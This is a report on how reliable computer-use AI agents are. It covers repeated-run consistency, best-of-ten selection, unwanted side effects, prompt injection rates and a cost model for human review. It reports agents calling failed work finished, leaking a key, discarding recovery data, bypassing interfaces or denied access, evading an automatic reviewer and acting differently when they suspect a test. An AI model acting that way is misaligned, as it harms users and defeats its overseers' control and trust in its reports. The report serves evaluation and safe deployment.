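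The simulated user's feedback had the same problem. When a user asked for a note on a slide and Kimi K2.5 added a comment, the simulated user explained that it wanted speaker notes, which a real person could easily have said. But when a user asked Claude to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", Claude turned off screen dimming, which is what most people would mean. The script was checking a different setting, the length of time before the screen goes idle, and the simulated user told Claude that setting's exact name and the value it needed. Few real users would know either, and many would have been happy with the first result.

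Even telling an agent that its attempt failed requires knowledge that users often lack. As the previous section showed, agents often report failed work as finished, so someone has to inspect the result before a retry can begin. An agent can avoid some of these failures by asking the user before it acts, but only if it asks about the right thing.

### Plans from earlier runs

An agent may also fail because it chooses a different method each time. It might fill in a column by hand in one run and write a script in the next, and one method may be more likely to fail than the other.

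Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to steer agents toward the methods that worked. They ran each clarified task three times and had a language model compare the successful and failed runs. The model wrote a list of things to do and avoid and a step-by-step plan, and the agent received both on its next three runs. The researchers then repeated the process to revise the plan.

The share of tasks GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 57.6% to 61.8% and then to 65.1%. Kimi K2.5's share rose from 38.2% to 43.5%, then slipped to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2%, then rose to 66.2%. The researchers suspect Claude did worse because it tends to write code, whose effects may not appear on screen. The language model worked from descriptions of screenshots, so it may have missed what made Claude's runs succeed.

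This approach suits recurring work, such as a weekly report, because the agent can learn from last week's runs. But the researchers used the scoring script to label each run as a success or failure. A company would need people to label the runs, at least at the start, and a wrong label could add a bad step to the plan.

### An unchanged score with different successes

Agents are also inconsistent on tasks far too short for mistakes to build up. Guan and colleagues ran 278 of the ComponentBench tasks twice. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, passed 52.5% of them in each run, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time.

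The agent passed 146 tasks on each of two runs, but on the second run it failed 24 tasks it had passed before and passed 24 it had failed. It passed only 122 tasks, or 44% of the total, both times. Comparing the two averages would not have revealed these changes.

Results changed less often between runs when a model could act on page elements directly. Gemini 3 Flash had the same result on 97.5% of tasks with the Browser-Use framework and on 90.6% with screenshots alone. The other three models were also more consistent with Browser-Use, partly because they passed more tasks with it and so had fewer borderline ones. Results changed mostly on medium and hard tasks and on sliders and drag controls, which were already difficult for agents.

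This matters when a company compares two agents or installs an update. If an agent's average success rate stays the same after an update but it fails an important task it used to complete, the update may have caused the failure, or the agent may always have been unreliable at that task. The company can tell which only if it ran the task several times before the update.

### Repeated runs on the models of late 2026

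The models in the April study are old by late-2026 standards, and at least one newer model is far more consistent on short tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which mainly measures speed, ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. Astra solved 42 tasks all five times (a pass^5 of 84%), two tasks four times and six tasks never. Its pass@5 was 88%, and its average success rate per run was 87.2%.

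Of Astra's 32 failed runs, 30 were on the same six tasks, which it failed every time, so retrying would hardly have helped. Some of the six may be among OSWorld's faulty tasks, but the counts alone aren't enough to tell. With a faster method of input and output, Astra was slightly less consistent, solving 40 tasks all five times.

These figures are encouraging but narrow. The sample of fifty tasks is small, and every run began on the same desktop with the same prompt.

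The gap is wider on business tasks with more rules and conversation. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. A run passed only if every required record was right and the agent had changed nothing else. The agents used software tools instead of a screen, so the exact rates may not carry over to computer use.

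| Model | Average per run | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |

Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average score, but Astra succeeded on all 20 attempts at more than two and a half times as many tasks. Kimi K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, so it would be a reasonable choice where failures are easy to spot and retry. Astra would be much better for work that nobody checks. Opus 5 leads Astra by eight points on average but by less than one point on tasks completed all 20 times.

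Some of the variation may come from the simulated users rather than the agents. A language model played the customer or employee in each conversation, and its replies could differ from run to run.

Testers also have to decide which failures to count. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and discards runs in which the test equipment broke down, for example because the virtual machine stopped responding or the account ran out of credit. That is fair when comparing models, but a company judging a whole product should count those failures too, because they still leave the user with an unfinished task.

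There is less evidence on long tasks because each run takes so much time and money. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each passed 12 of 14 tasks, but they failed different ones. These results come from one recorded run per task, and the paper advises caution in interpreting single outcomes of long runs. Claude Fable 5.1's five-run average of 41.7% on OSWorld 2.0 also doesn't show how consistently the model succeeds, since the share of workflows it finished all five times could be anywhere from zero to 41.7%.

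### Running several attempts and keeping the best

If an agent succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, one remedy is to run it several times and keep the best result. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which Agent S3 used to reach 72.6% on OSWorld.

1. Ten agents attempt the task on separate virtual machines that start from the same snapshot.
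2. For each action, a language model compares the screenshots before and after it and writes down what changed. For a click, it also gets a marker at the target and an enlarged view of that part of the screen, so it can see whether the click worked.
3. The notes from each attempt form a short account of what that agent did, with the first and last screenshots attached.
4. Another model reads all ten accounts side by side and picks one attempt as the result.

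The method raised the success rate from 62.6% to 69.9% with GPT-5, and from 49.8% to 60.2% with the weaker GPT-5 mini. When a judge rated GPT-5 mini's ten attempts one at a time, instead of comparing them with one another, and kept the highest-rated one, the rate was only 50.4%.

The selecting model could make a difference on the 159 tasks that had at least one good attempt and one bad one. According to the scoring scripts, it chose correctly in 78.4% of them. The researchers then reviewed the choices scored as wrong, judged many of them acceptable, and raised the figure to 92.8%. Because they reviewed only the apparent errors, the figure could only go up. In one of the remaining mistakes, a model overlooked a minus sign in front of a number.

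Spreading the same number of attempts across more models makes it more likely that at least one succeeds, but can make the successful attempt harder to identify. With two attempts each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, at least one attempt succeeded on 79.1% of tasks, and the selected attempt succeeded on 71.6%. With one attempt from each of four models, at least one succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, but the selected attempt succeeded on 68.4%.

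Extra attempts are also expensive. One GPT-5 attempt cost an average of $0.72, or about $1.15 per completed task. Running ten attempts instead of one on 100 tasks would add about $650 and complete about seven more tasks, or roughly $90 per additional task. This excludes the cost of describing and comparing the attempts.

The main obstacle to running ten agents and selecting one result outside a test is that all ten act before the model selects. If each agent had a 62.6% chance of successfully ordering a printer cartridge, the user would receive about six cartridges on average, because deleting the other virtual machines wouldn't cancel the extra orders.

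Simultaneous attempts on separate machines can still interfere with one another if they share an online account. One agent may empty a shopping cart that another has just filled, or reply to a message that another is still reading. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* acknowledges this problem for email, cloud storage and shopping carts, and warns that it can also arise when agents run at the same time on a user's own desktop.

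The method is safer when the agents only produce drafts. Ten agents could each prepare an expense claim on a copy of the user's files, and only the selected claim would go to the finance office. This works only if the agents can do everything before submission without changing a shared record. A website that saves each field as the agent types would break that condition.

Another option is to choose between actions instead of finished attempts. At each step, the model proposes several actions, a judge picks one, and the harness carries out only that action. GTA1, which works this way, scored 63.4% on OSWorld with GPT-5. This method places only one order because the agent follows a single path. If the agent starts with a bad plan, the judge can choose the best next step within that plan, but it has no finished alternative to switch to. The judge also has to recognize an irreversible mistake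 before the agent makes it, when there is no result to inspect.

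## Unwanted side effects and hostile web pages

An agent can do everything the user asked and still cause harm. Task scores often don't reflect this harm because they measure whether the agent produced the requested result, which a leaked password or a deleted file may not affect.

*OSWorld 2.0* adds separate safety checks to some of its tasks. In her September 2026 talk on the benchmark, Yuan described three kinds: checks for leaked secrets, checks for harmful side effects such as deleted files, and tests of whether agents avoid unsafe lookalikes of the benchmark's websites. The side-effect checks also cover excessive disk use, leftover background processes and weakened security settings, such as a user account gaining administrator rights.

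### Full marks and a leaked key

In Task 026, the agent has to complete a machine-learning project on healthcare and upload the code to GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code. The benchmark's creators planted fake credentials in the project files. In the run Yuan and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every check on the task itself, but its upload included an API key, a secret code that lets a program use someone's account.

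The agent had two chances to catch this. At step 36, it displayed a settings file containing credentials and dismissed them as "not relevant". At step 56, it opened a program that had the key in its code, but used the code only to work out how the program ran. At step 391, it looked through the uploaded files, found that program among them and treated the job as complete.

When the agent checked its work, it looked only at whether the files had arrived. If the key had been real, anyone who could read the project could have used the account. The owner would have had to cancel the key, because GitLab keeps earlier versions of a file even after someone deletes it.

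### A full disk and discarded recovery data

In an audio-mixing task, an agent detected that the computer had only about 398 MB of free disk space and downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway. The disk ended up full. On a user's computer, that could crash the system or stop other programs from saving their work.

In Task 092, the agent has to put a spinning 3D logo on a presentation slide. GPT-5.5 had trouble controlling LibreOffice and ran a command to force all LibreOffice windows to close five times. When LibreOffice then offered to recover the presentation, the agent clicked Discard and confirmed the choice at the next prompt.

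The run received a partial score of 75%, based on how much of the slide was right. On a user's computer, the same command could also have closed an unsaved letter or spreadsheet, and the recovery data might have been the only copy of the latest changes.

Yuan and colleagues give examples of capable models causing these harmful side effects during ordinary office tasks, but they do not report a failure rate.

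### Going around the interface

Yuan and colleagues counted related behaviors in 216 runs, 108 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agent extracted hidden application state (information that a program holds but doesn't display) in 30 runs (14%) and bypassed the visible interface in 72 (33%). The table shows the number of runs with each behavior. A run can count in several rows, so the bypass totals are smaller than the sums of their rows.

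| Behavior | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Read hidden browser data | 14 | 14 |
| Read an application's internal database | 2 | 0 |
| **Any extraction of hidden state** | **16** | **14** |
| Changed the system environment | 6 | 35 |
| Forced an application to close | 11 | 12 |
| Changed an application's internal state directly | 6 | 1 |
| Used a hidden programming interface | 6 | 3 |
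| Reused a login session's credentials | 7 | 5 |
| **Any bypass of the interface** | **27** | **45** |

The 33% figure combines different behaviors. Nearly half of the bypass labels are for changes to the system environment, mostly by Opus 4.7. The last three kinds of bypass, which come closest to getting around a website's or program's own controls, have 28 labels in total, so they apply to at most 13% of the runs. GPT-5.5 accounts for 19 of those 28, although Opus 4.7 has more bypass labels overall.

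Reading a page's code can be a sensible precaution. In the concert-ticket task described earlier, an agent that never read the code could buy the wrong seats. Yuan and colleagues accept inspecting the code by itself, but object to an agent using what it finds there to change the application directly.

GPT-5.5 did this in the hotel-booking task after having trouble with the moving pop-up and the buttons. It used the browser's logged-in session to open the checkout through the site's internal commands, then reached the final page by writing its own web address containing the hotel, room, dates and price. The run received full marks, and the agent correctly stopped before entering personal details.

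Yuan and colleagues say a safer agent would have kept using the visible controls, asked for help or stopped with an explanation. That standard is strict when a button is just broken, and many users would welcome a workaround. But a booking button may also check that the room is still available or show the cancellation terms, and an agent that bypasses the button may skip such steps without detecting it. A price written into a web address could also be out of date.

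A shortcut is therefore harmless if it only saves clicks, as when an agent reads a total from a page's code. It is a fault if it skips something that protects the user or someone else, such as LibreOffice's recovery warning. The hotel booking is a borderline case because the agent couldn't know whether its shortcut skipped such a protection.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has just met an explicit restriction, such as a message denying it access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI built the test after it had finished training Astra, so the test was not part of that training. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI ran the models without the outside controls that might have stopped them.

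### OpenAI's computer-use safety test

OpenAI also measures how often agents cause harm in computer-use tasks, using an internal benchmark on which lower scores are better.

| Model | Harm rate | Harm rate with automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke misbehavior, so a user shouldn't expect GPT-5.6 Sol to cause harm in a fifth of ordinary jobs. OpenAI also competes with Anthropic, whose Claude models were in the comparison. All the models ran in a generic harness, without the automatic review and confirmation rules in OpenAI's products or any protections that Anthropic's products add. OpenAI acknowledges that differences in the developers' safeguards and computer tools remained.

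Astra has a large lead over its predecessor, which comes from the same developer. Its lead over the Claude models is weaker evidence about the products people use, because Anthropic's models had no comparable result with automatic review. Automatic review changed Sol's result by more than the gap between any two models in the table, except the gap between Sol and Astra.

The system card breaks down the results of a similar test by type of harm. The agents worked in realistic email, messaging, browsing, project-management and sales applications. The instructions were ambiguous, the permissions were complicated and some items were easy to confuse, but every task could be completed safely. The table shows the rate for each type of harm without confirmation rules.

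| Type of harm | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Disclosing data | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Weakening security | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| All tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Sol's rate for transactions is twice its overall rate, so each row probably covers only the tasks in which that harm could occur. Both models were more likely to spend money or share information without permission than to delete or break something. A backup can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall a message or cancel a purchase. Giving the agents rules for when to ask for approval lowered the overall rate to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

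These measures count only harm, so an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score. A user also needs to know how many tasks the agent finished without causing harm. Some of the business tests in the previous section came closer to measuring this by failing any run in which the agent changed something it shouldn't have.

### What automatic review catches

In OpenAI's Codex, automatic review works as follows.

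1. The agent proposes a command that would act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it can work freely.
2. A second model judges whether the command is safe.
3. If the second model finds it unsafe, Codex blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything similar.
4. The agent can then look for a safer method or end the task.

On 1,000 tasks like those in OpenAI's benchmark, review would reduce the number in which Sol causes harm from 220 to 43, or by about 80%. For Astra, it would reduce the number from 24 to 18, or by 25%. Sol with review still caused harm more often than Astra without it, so a reviewer is a poor substitute for a more careful agent.

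Review may help Astra less because the mistakes Astra still makes are harder to judge. OpenAI later tested the reviewer on invented cases involving its dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own cloud computers. The reviewer did somewhat worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorized an action. However, OpenAI does not say how many tasks its computer-use benchmark has, so the fall from 2.4% to 1.8% could reflect only a few tasks.

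A block also works only if the agent complies with it. In a separate test, Sol tried to get around the reviewer's decision in 5% of runs, usually by trying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a gap in a reviewer that OpenAI had deliberately misconfigured. Astra didn't try to get around the reviewer in any run.

Safety checks can also make an agent less useful. OpenAI says its extra checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review an action before the agent continues. In Astra tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface, the interruption stops the task, which leaves an unattended job unfinished.

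### Ordinary work and longer assignments

Harm is much rarer in tasks that were not chosen to provoke it. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past use of Codex and simulated the next turn of each with both Astra and Sol. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehavior, meaning something a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's.

Astra's rate comes to about one flag per 1,600 tasks. A company that gave it 1,000 similar tasks a day could expect one every day or two. The risk over a whole task may be higher, since OpenAI simulated only one turn per task. These were also coding tasks, so the rate may not apply to operating a browser. In one flagged case, Astra had to add fake users to a test workspace. When it was denied access through the normal method, it created them directly in the database without asking.

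The models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The exclusion would miss any suspicion that the models did not state.

Longer assignments give an agent more chances to exceed its permission. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in one workspace, where what they were allowed to do often changed without the user saying so. A typical mistake was carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. Moderate violations occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the violations was severe. In a different test, dots adapted correctly in all 17 cases in which a permission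 changed explicitly, so they had more trouble when they had to infer the limits.

### Instructions planted in pages and messages

Agents can cause harm through their own mistakes, but also because someone deliberately misleads them. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in a web page, message or file, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction.

AI agents are vulnerable to hostile web pages because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents in the same form, as text or images, and has to infer from context which instructions to follow. A hostile page can redirect the agent to a different task, which the agent may then carry out correctly for the attacker.

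An agent can't protect itself by ignoring every instruction it finds. In the purchase-order task, for example, it is supposed to follow the manager's chat messages. A hostile message may look similar, so the agent has to consider who sent it and whether the user would want the agent to follow it.

This makes prompt injection a matter of reliability as well as security. Ordinary benchmarks barely measure it, because most of their tasks contain no hostile text. Attackers can also adapt and try again after a failed attack, unlike ordinary obstacles such as a blurred icon or a slow menu.

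### How often planted instructions work

The table compares three sets of results. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, as an agent operating a graphical interface. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, worked with OpenAI to run 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool-use and computer-use agents. OpenAI's internal test used attacks generated by another AI system. When there was more than one attempt, the rate is the chance that at least one succeeded. A dash means the developer doesn't specify the safeguards.

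| Test | Model | Safeguards | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 200 | 57.1% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 15 | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra | On | 15 | 8.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | – | 1 | 0.21% |

The rows can't be used to rank the developers, because the attacks and the number of attempts differ. In Anthropic's test, safeguards lowered the attack success rate over 200 attempts by about 21 percentage points, but it remained above 50%. The same model resisted all attacks in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. Resistance in one kind of work is therefore poor evidence of resistance in another, and Gray Swan's figures average over several kinds.

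The number of attempts also makes a large difference. If all of Gray Swan's scenarios were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, Astra's 8.5% over 15 attempts would correspond to a single-attempt rate of

$$1 - (1 - 0.085)^{1/15} \approx 0.6\%$$

If some scenarios were easier to attack than others, the average for a single attempt would be higher, though no more than 8.5%.

Even a low attack success rate can add up for an agent that reads a lot. At 0.21% per attack, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks succeeds is about 19%. But when OpenAI tested dots on email in 100 runs, each with 500 messages, 166 of them hostile, none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. A rate of 0.21% would have produced about 35 successes. The dots worked under confirmation rules and faced different attacks, so both results can be right.

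Even with no successes in 100 runs, the true success rate could be as high as about 3% per run. Human testers also found weaknesses that the automated attacks missed. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules in response. It says the remaining known attacks usually need considerable preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques.

Agents may be more vulnerable to planted instructions when they are stuck. In another OpenAI test, the agent had to do a browsing task without an internet connection, but it could reach a message board containing planted instructions, such as one to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of the runs in which it found the board. GPT-6 Sol did so in 11%, and Astra in none, although Astra interacted with the board in 27%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to bring out this behavior, so the rates overstate the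 everyday risk.

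## When an agent can be left to work alone

A user can leave an agent alone, check its result afterwards, or approve its actions while it works. The right choice depends on how often the agent fails, how much harm a failure would do, and whether anyone would notice the failure. A 90% success rate may be enough for sorting photos but far too low for paying suppliers.

### What a review is worth

Let *p* be the chance that a run succeeds, and *u* the share of failures that nobody notices without a review. A noticed failure costs *R* to repair, and an unnoticed one causes a loss of *L*. Without a review, failures cost an average of (1 − *p*)[(1 − *u*)*R* + *uL*] per run. If a review catches every failure, they cost only (1 − *p*)*R*. Reviewing each run therefore pays when it costs less than the difference:

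$$\text{value of a review} = (1-p)\,u\,(L-R)$$

Suppose an agent enters supplier invoices into an accounting system and gets 90% of them right. Staff would notice half of its mistakes without a review and fix each for $10, while an unnoticed mistake costs $200. Reviewing a run would then save up to 0.10 × 0.5 × $190 = $9.50, or $0.95 if the agent gets 99% right. If comparing an invoice with its record takes three minutes and a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, each review costs $3. Checking every run would therefore save money at 90% accuracy but lose money at 99%.

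These figures are illustrative, and the required success rate depends heavily on *L*. If a review costs $3, the agent above can work without review once it succeeds more than 96.8% of the time. With a loss of $2,000 per unnoticed mistake, that threshold rises to 99.7%.

A review that catches only a share *q* of the mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed is worth *q* times as much as one that catches them all. The vision-language judge that passed about 28% of failed OSWorld runs would be worth about $6.85 per run in the 90% case, before counting the time people lose to its false alarms.

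Checking one run in ten prevents only about a tenth of the losses, but it lets a company estimate *p* and *u*. About 300 checked runs without a failure would support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1%, provided the runs resemble the work the agent will do next. A company needs a separate estimate for each kind of task, because an agent may succeed at one task every time and fail another every time.

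### Losses that are permanent or rare

The formula assumes that a failure is easy to repair once someone notices it. If an agent wires money to a stranger and someone notices an hour later, the money may be impossible to recover. In that case *R* is about as large as *L*, and reviewing the run afterward has almost no benefit.

A review before the payment is worth more because it prevents the loss whether or not anyone would have noticed the mistake later. The term *u* therefore drops out, and the value becomes (1 − *p*)(*L* − *R*), where *R* is now the cost of correcting a draft. With the same numbers, that is $19 per run at 90% success and $1.90 at 99%. For the 99% agent, a $1.50 check would be worth its cost before a step that can't be undone, but not on repairable work.

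Rare losses are harder to plan for because a company's own records may not show them. Suppose one in 100 of the 99% agent's unnoticed failures costs $50,000 instead of $200. The average loss per unnoticed failure rises to $698, and a review after each run is worth $3.44 instead of $0.95. Such a loss happens on average once in 20,000 runs. A company that has completed 1,000 runs has about a 95% chance of never having seen one, in which case its records would support the $0.95 figure.

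The average loss is also a good guide only when whoever bears the loss can absorb it. A household that would be ruined by a $50,000 mistake should pay more than $3.44 to avoid the risk, for the same reason that people insure their homes. A hard spending limit may be better protection than a reviewer. A $500 limit on the agent's payment card would block a $50,000 payment without anyone having to catch it.

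### Success rates on tests of office work

To use the formula, a company needs realistic values of *p* and *u*. Tests built from business workflows give more realistic values than most benchmarks do, although many of these tests don't involve a screen.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) is a test from Zapier, a company that sells workflow automation, based on jobs that its customers find hard to automate. It simulates businesses with 47 applications, including customer databases, inboxes and spreadsheets. The agent gets one instruction, can't ask questions and works through programming interfaces. It succeeds at a task only if the final data passes every scored check, including checks for things that shouldn't have happened, such as an email to the wrong team.

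In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, an agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right people. The database contains three companies with similar names, and the rule for whom to notify is in an email. The deal is worth €120,000, and the spreadsheet lists two exchange rates. An agent that uses the older one will report $132,000 instead of $156,000, in a message that otherwise looks normal.

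In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. By September, OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 models led in all six business areas on Zapier's leaderboard, with scores from 39% in human resources to 68% in operations. Progress has been rapid, but even at 68% an agent would fail about a third of its tasks.

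These rates probably understate how well agents do ordinary office work, because Shepard and Salimans made easy tasks harder by adding irrelevant data, misleading records and overriding rules. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that completed 1.5% of the main test, scored 97% on a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions.

They also wrote a hint sheet for each task to confirm that the task was solvable. The hints named the interfaces to use and gave clues about the values to enter, but not the values themselves. With this help, even smaller models scored around 80% to 100%. A company with a recurring workflow could write a similar procedure once and use it every week, which might raise *p* more than switching models would.

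An organization should still test the model it plans to use. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same score in April, but each failed about 70% of the tasks the other completed.

The results for *u* are discouraging. Shepard and Salimans found that the agent reported success in 72% of failures with Opus, 84% with GPT-5.4 and 91% with Gemini. A user who relies on the agent's own report would miss most failures, unless a customer complained or a colleague spotted the mistake. If *u* is 0.84 instead of 0.5, a review of the 90% agent is worth about $16 per run.

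The same agents look much closer to ready when they get partial credit. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) introduced an independent version of the test, which measures the share of objectives a model completes without violating a guardrail (a rule about what it must not do). In late November, Gemini 4 Neon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* leaderboard, with 79.3%. It completed 94% of its objectives if violations are ignored. An office that checked only whether the work got done would miss that 15-point difference.

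*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers a wider range of professions, with more than 1,000 tasks in 55 fields and contributions from over 250 industry experts. In June, the average full pass rate on its hardest tier was below 1%. OpenAI later reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on the exam, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The June figure covers only the hardest tier and averages over many systems, while OpenAI's may give partial credit, as its comparison for GPT-6.2 Astra did. The exam is also a weak measure of how well agents use graphical software, since most of its public tasks don't mainly rely on it.

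In a test of office work, GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports on all five attempts (a measure called pass^5), according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK.

*READY or Not* (2026) argues that tests such as Agents' Last Exam mostly measure whether an agent completes the work and how well. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent also needs to know what happens when it fails.

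### Whether supervision saves any time

A supervised agent can be useful even if it usually fails, as long as it leaves the user with less work than doing the whole job by hand. OSWorld 2.0 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 96 minutes, and the best agents complete roughly a third of them. If checking each result took 20 minutes and the other two-thirds needed an average of 45 minutes of repair, the user would spend an average of 50 minutes per workflow instead of about 96.

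The saving disappears if the user has to watch the agent. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per workflow, and watching for that long would bring the total to 90 minutes. The saving also disappears if mistakes are hard to find. If checking took 50 minutes and each repair took 70, the user would spend 97 minutes, slightly more than the work takes by hand.

Short tasks leave even less time for supervision. People needed a median of 112 seconds for the original OSWorld tasks, many of which take about six actions. Writing an instruction might take 30 seconds and approving six actions another 60, so an agent that needed approval for every action would save the user at most 22 seconds.

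Some large companies evidently find agents' work worth reviewing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites examples from the companies' own accounts. Each week, the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes after human review. At the Singaporean bank DBS, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. The American bank BNY has more than 125 AI uses in operation.

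However, these figures measure use and don't show how often the agents were wrong. Stripe's count leaves out rejected changes and the time reviewers spent. It is also evidence for supervised work, because people reviewed the changes first. Code is unusually easy to check, since automated tests can catch many mistakes before a person looks at it.

Sceptics can cite Shepard and Salimans's reason for scoring strictly: "Businesses do not want partially completed workflows." A reviewer who has to reopen every receipt to find one wrong amount still has most of the job to do. This objection is strongest when gathering the facts takes most of the time, as with the conference expense claim. It is weak for tasks such as a slide deck, which may take hours to make and minutes to review.

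Using an agent under supervision is already worthwhile when checking its work is much quicker than doing it, provided the user can do something else while it runs. Doing the work by hand often takes less time when the task is a few quick clicks in familiar software, or when a person can verify the result only by repeating the research.

### Sorting work by four properties

Four properties of a task largely determine how much supervision it needs. Longer tasks usually lower *p*, and review takes less effort when the result is easy to check. If the user can undo the result, *R* stays well below *L*. Content from strangers brings a risk of prompt injection. The table gives one example of each common combination.

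| Task | Length | Cheap to check? | Can the user undo it? | Untrusted content? | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the user's own photos by date | Short | Yes | Yes, from a copy | No | Leave the agent alone |
| Copy 300 stock counts into a workbook with a known total | Long | Yes | Yes, from a copy | No | Leave it alone, then compare the total and some rows |
| Combine a year of inconsistent internal sales reports | Long | No | Yes | No | Treat the result as a draft and trace the important figures |
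| Send a reminder to a named client | Short | Yes | No | No | Approve the message and address before it goes out |
| Compare the price of a vacuum cleaner at ten unfamiliar shops | Short | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leave it alone in a browser with no signed-in accounts |
| Prepare and submit a travel expense claim | Long | Partly | Only before submission | Some, in emails | Let the agent prepare the claim, then check and submit it |
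| Answer a full inbox and pay the bills in it | Long | No | No | Yes | Don't leave it alone; divide the job |

An agent's access matters as much as its task. Comparing prices changes nothing, but if the browser is signed in to the user's email, a hostile page could get the agent to forward private messages. The user should therefore judge whether a task is reversible by the worst thing the agent could do with the accounts it can access.

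Dividing a job can make most of it safer to leave to an agent. An agent with read-only access to the inbox could list each bill's amount, due date and payee. The user would compare the list with known suppliers, then approve the payments. The agent could still get an amount wrong, but it couldn't send the money.

### What developers require

Developers' rules require human checks mostly at steps that are hard to undo. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, has three permission modes. In manual mode, the agent asks before every action. In automatic mode, it reviews each action for safety, blocks those it considers unsafe and asks the user when it needs approval. The third mode skips both approvals and automatic checks.

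The extension's side panel starts in automatic mode, so a user who wants to approve every action has to change the setting. Anthropic advises users to begin with websites they trust, avoid those with content from unknown people, and always confirm before the agent handles sensitive or high-risk tasks. It recommends the panel for modest jobs: comparing open tabs, copying details from a page into a form, or working through a website step by step while the user watches.

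Anthropic's earlier pilot had firmer rules. According to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, users had to give approval before the agent bought or published anything. They could restrict it to particular sites, and Anthropic blocked it from entire categories of sites, including financial services.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent pauses when a task needs a login, so the user can take over the browser and enter the password. OpenAI recommends enabling only the apps a task needs and warns against broad requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." According to AARP, the American organization for older people, ChatGPT asks permission before a purchase or an email and refuses high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT* reported that sending an email also required active supervision when the agent launched in 2025.

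An early mistake shows why purchases need confirmation. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that OpenAI's Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs. The loss was small, but the agent could presumably have placed a more expensive order.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring that reads the agent's reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorized. At launch, the model was off in business accounts until an administrator switched it on. OpenAI says monitoring can't replace a model that stays within what it is authorized to do on its own.

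Automatic review makes longer unattended runs practical, but it is mainly meant to stop unsafe actions. It may not block an expense claim with the wrong hotel total, because the user authorized the agent to submit the claim. Confirmation prompts can fail for a different reason: after approving 50 correct actions, a user may approve the next one without reading it.

### A reliability profile for agents in finance

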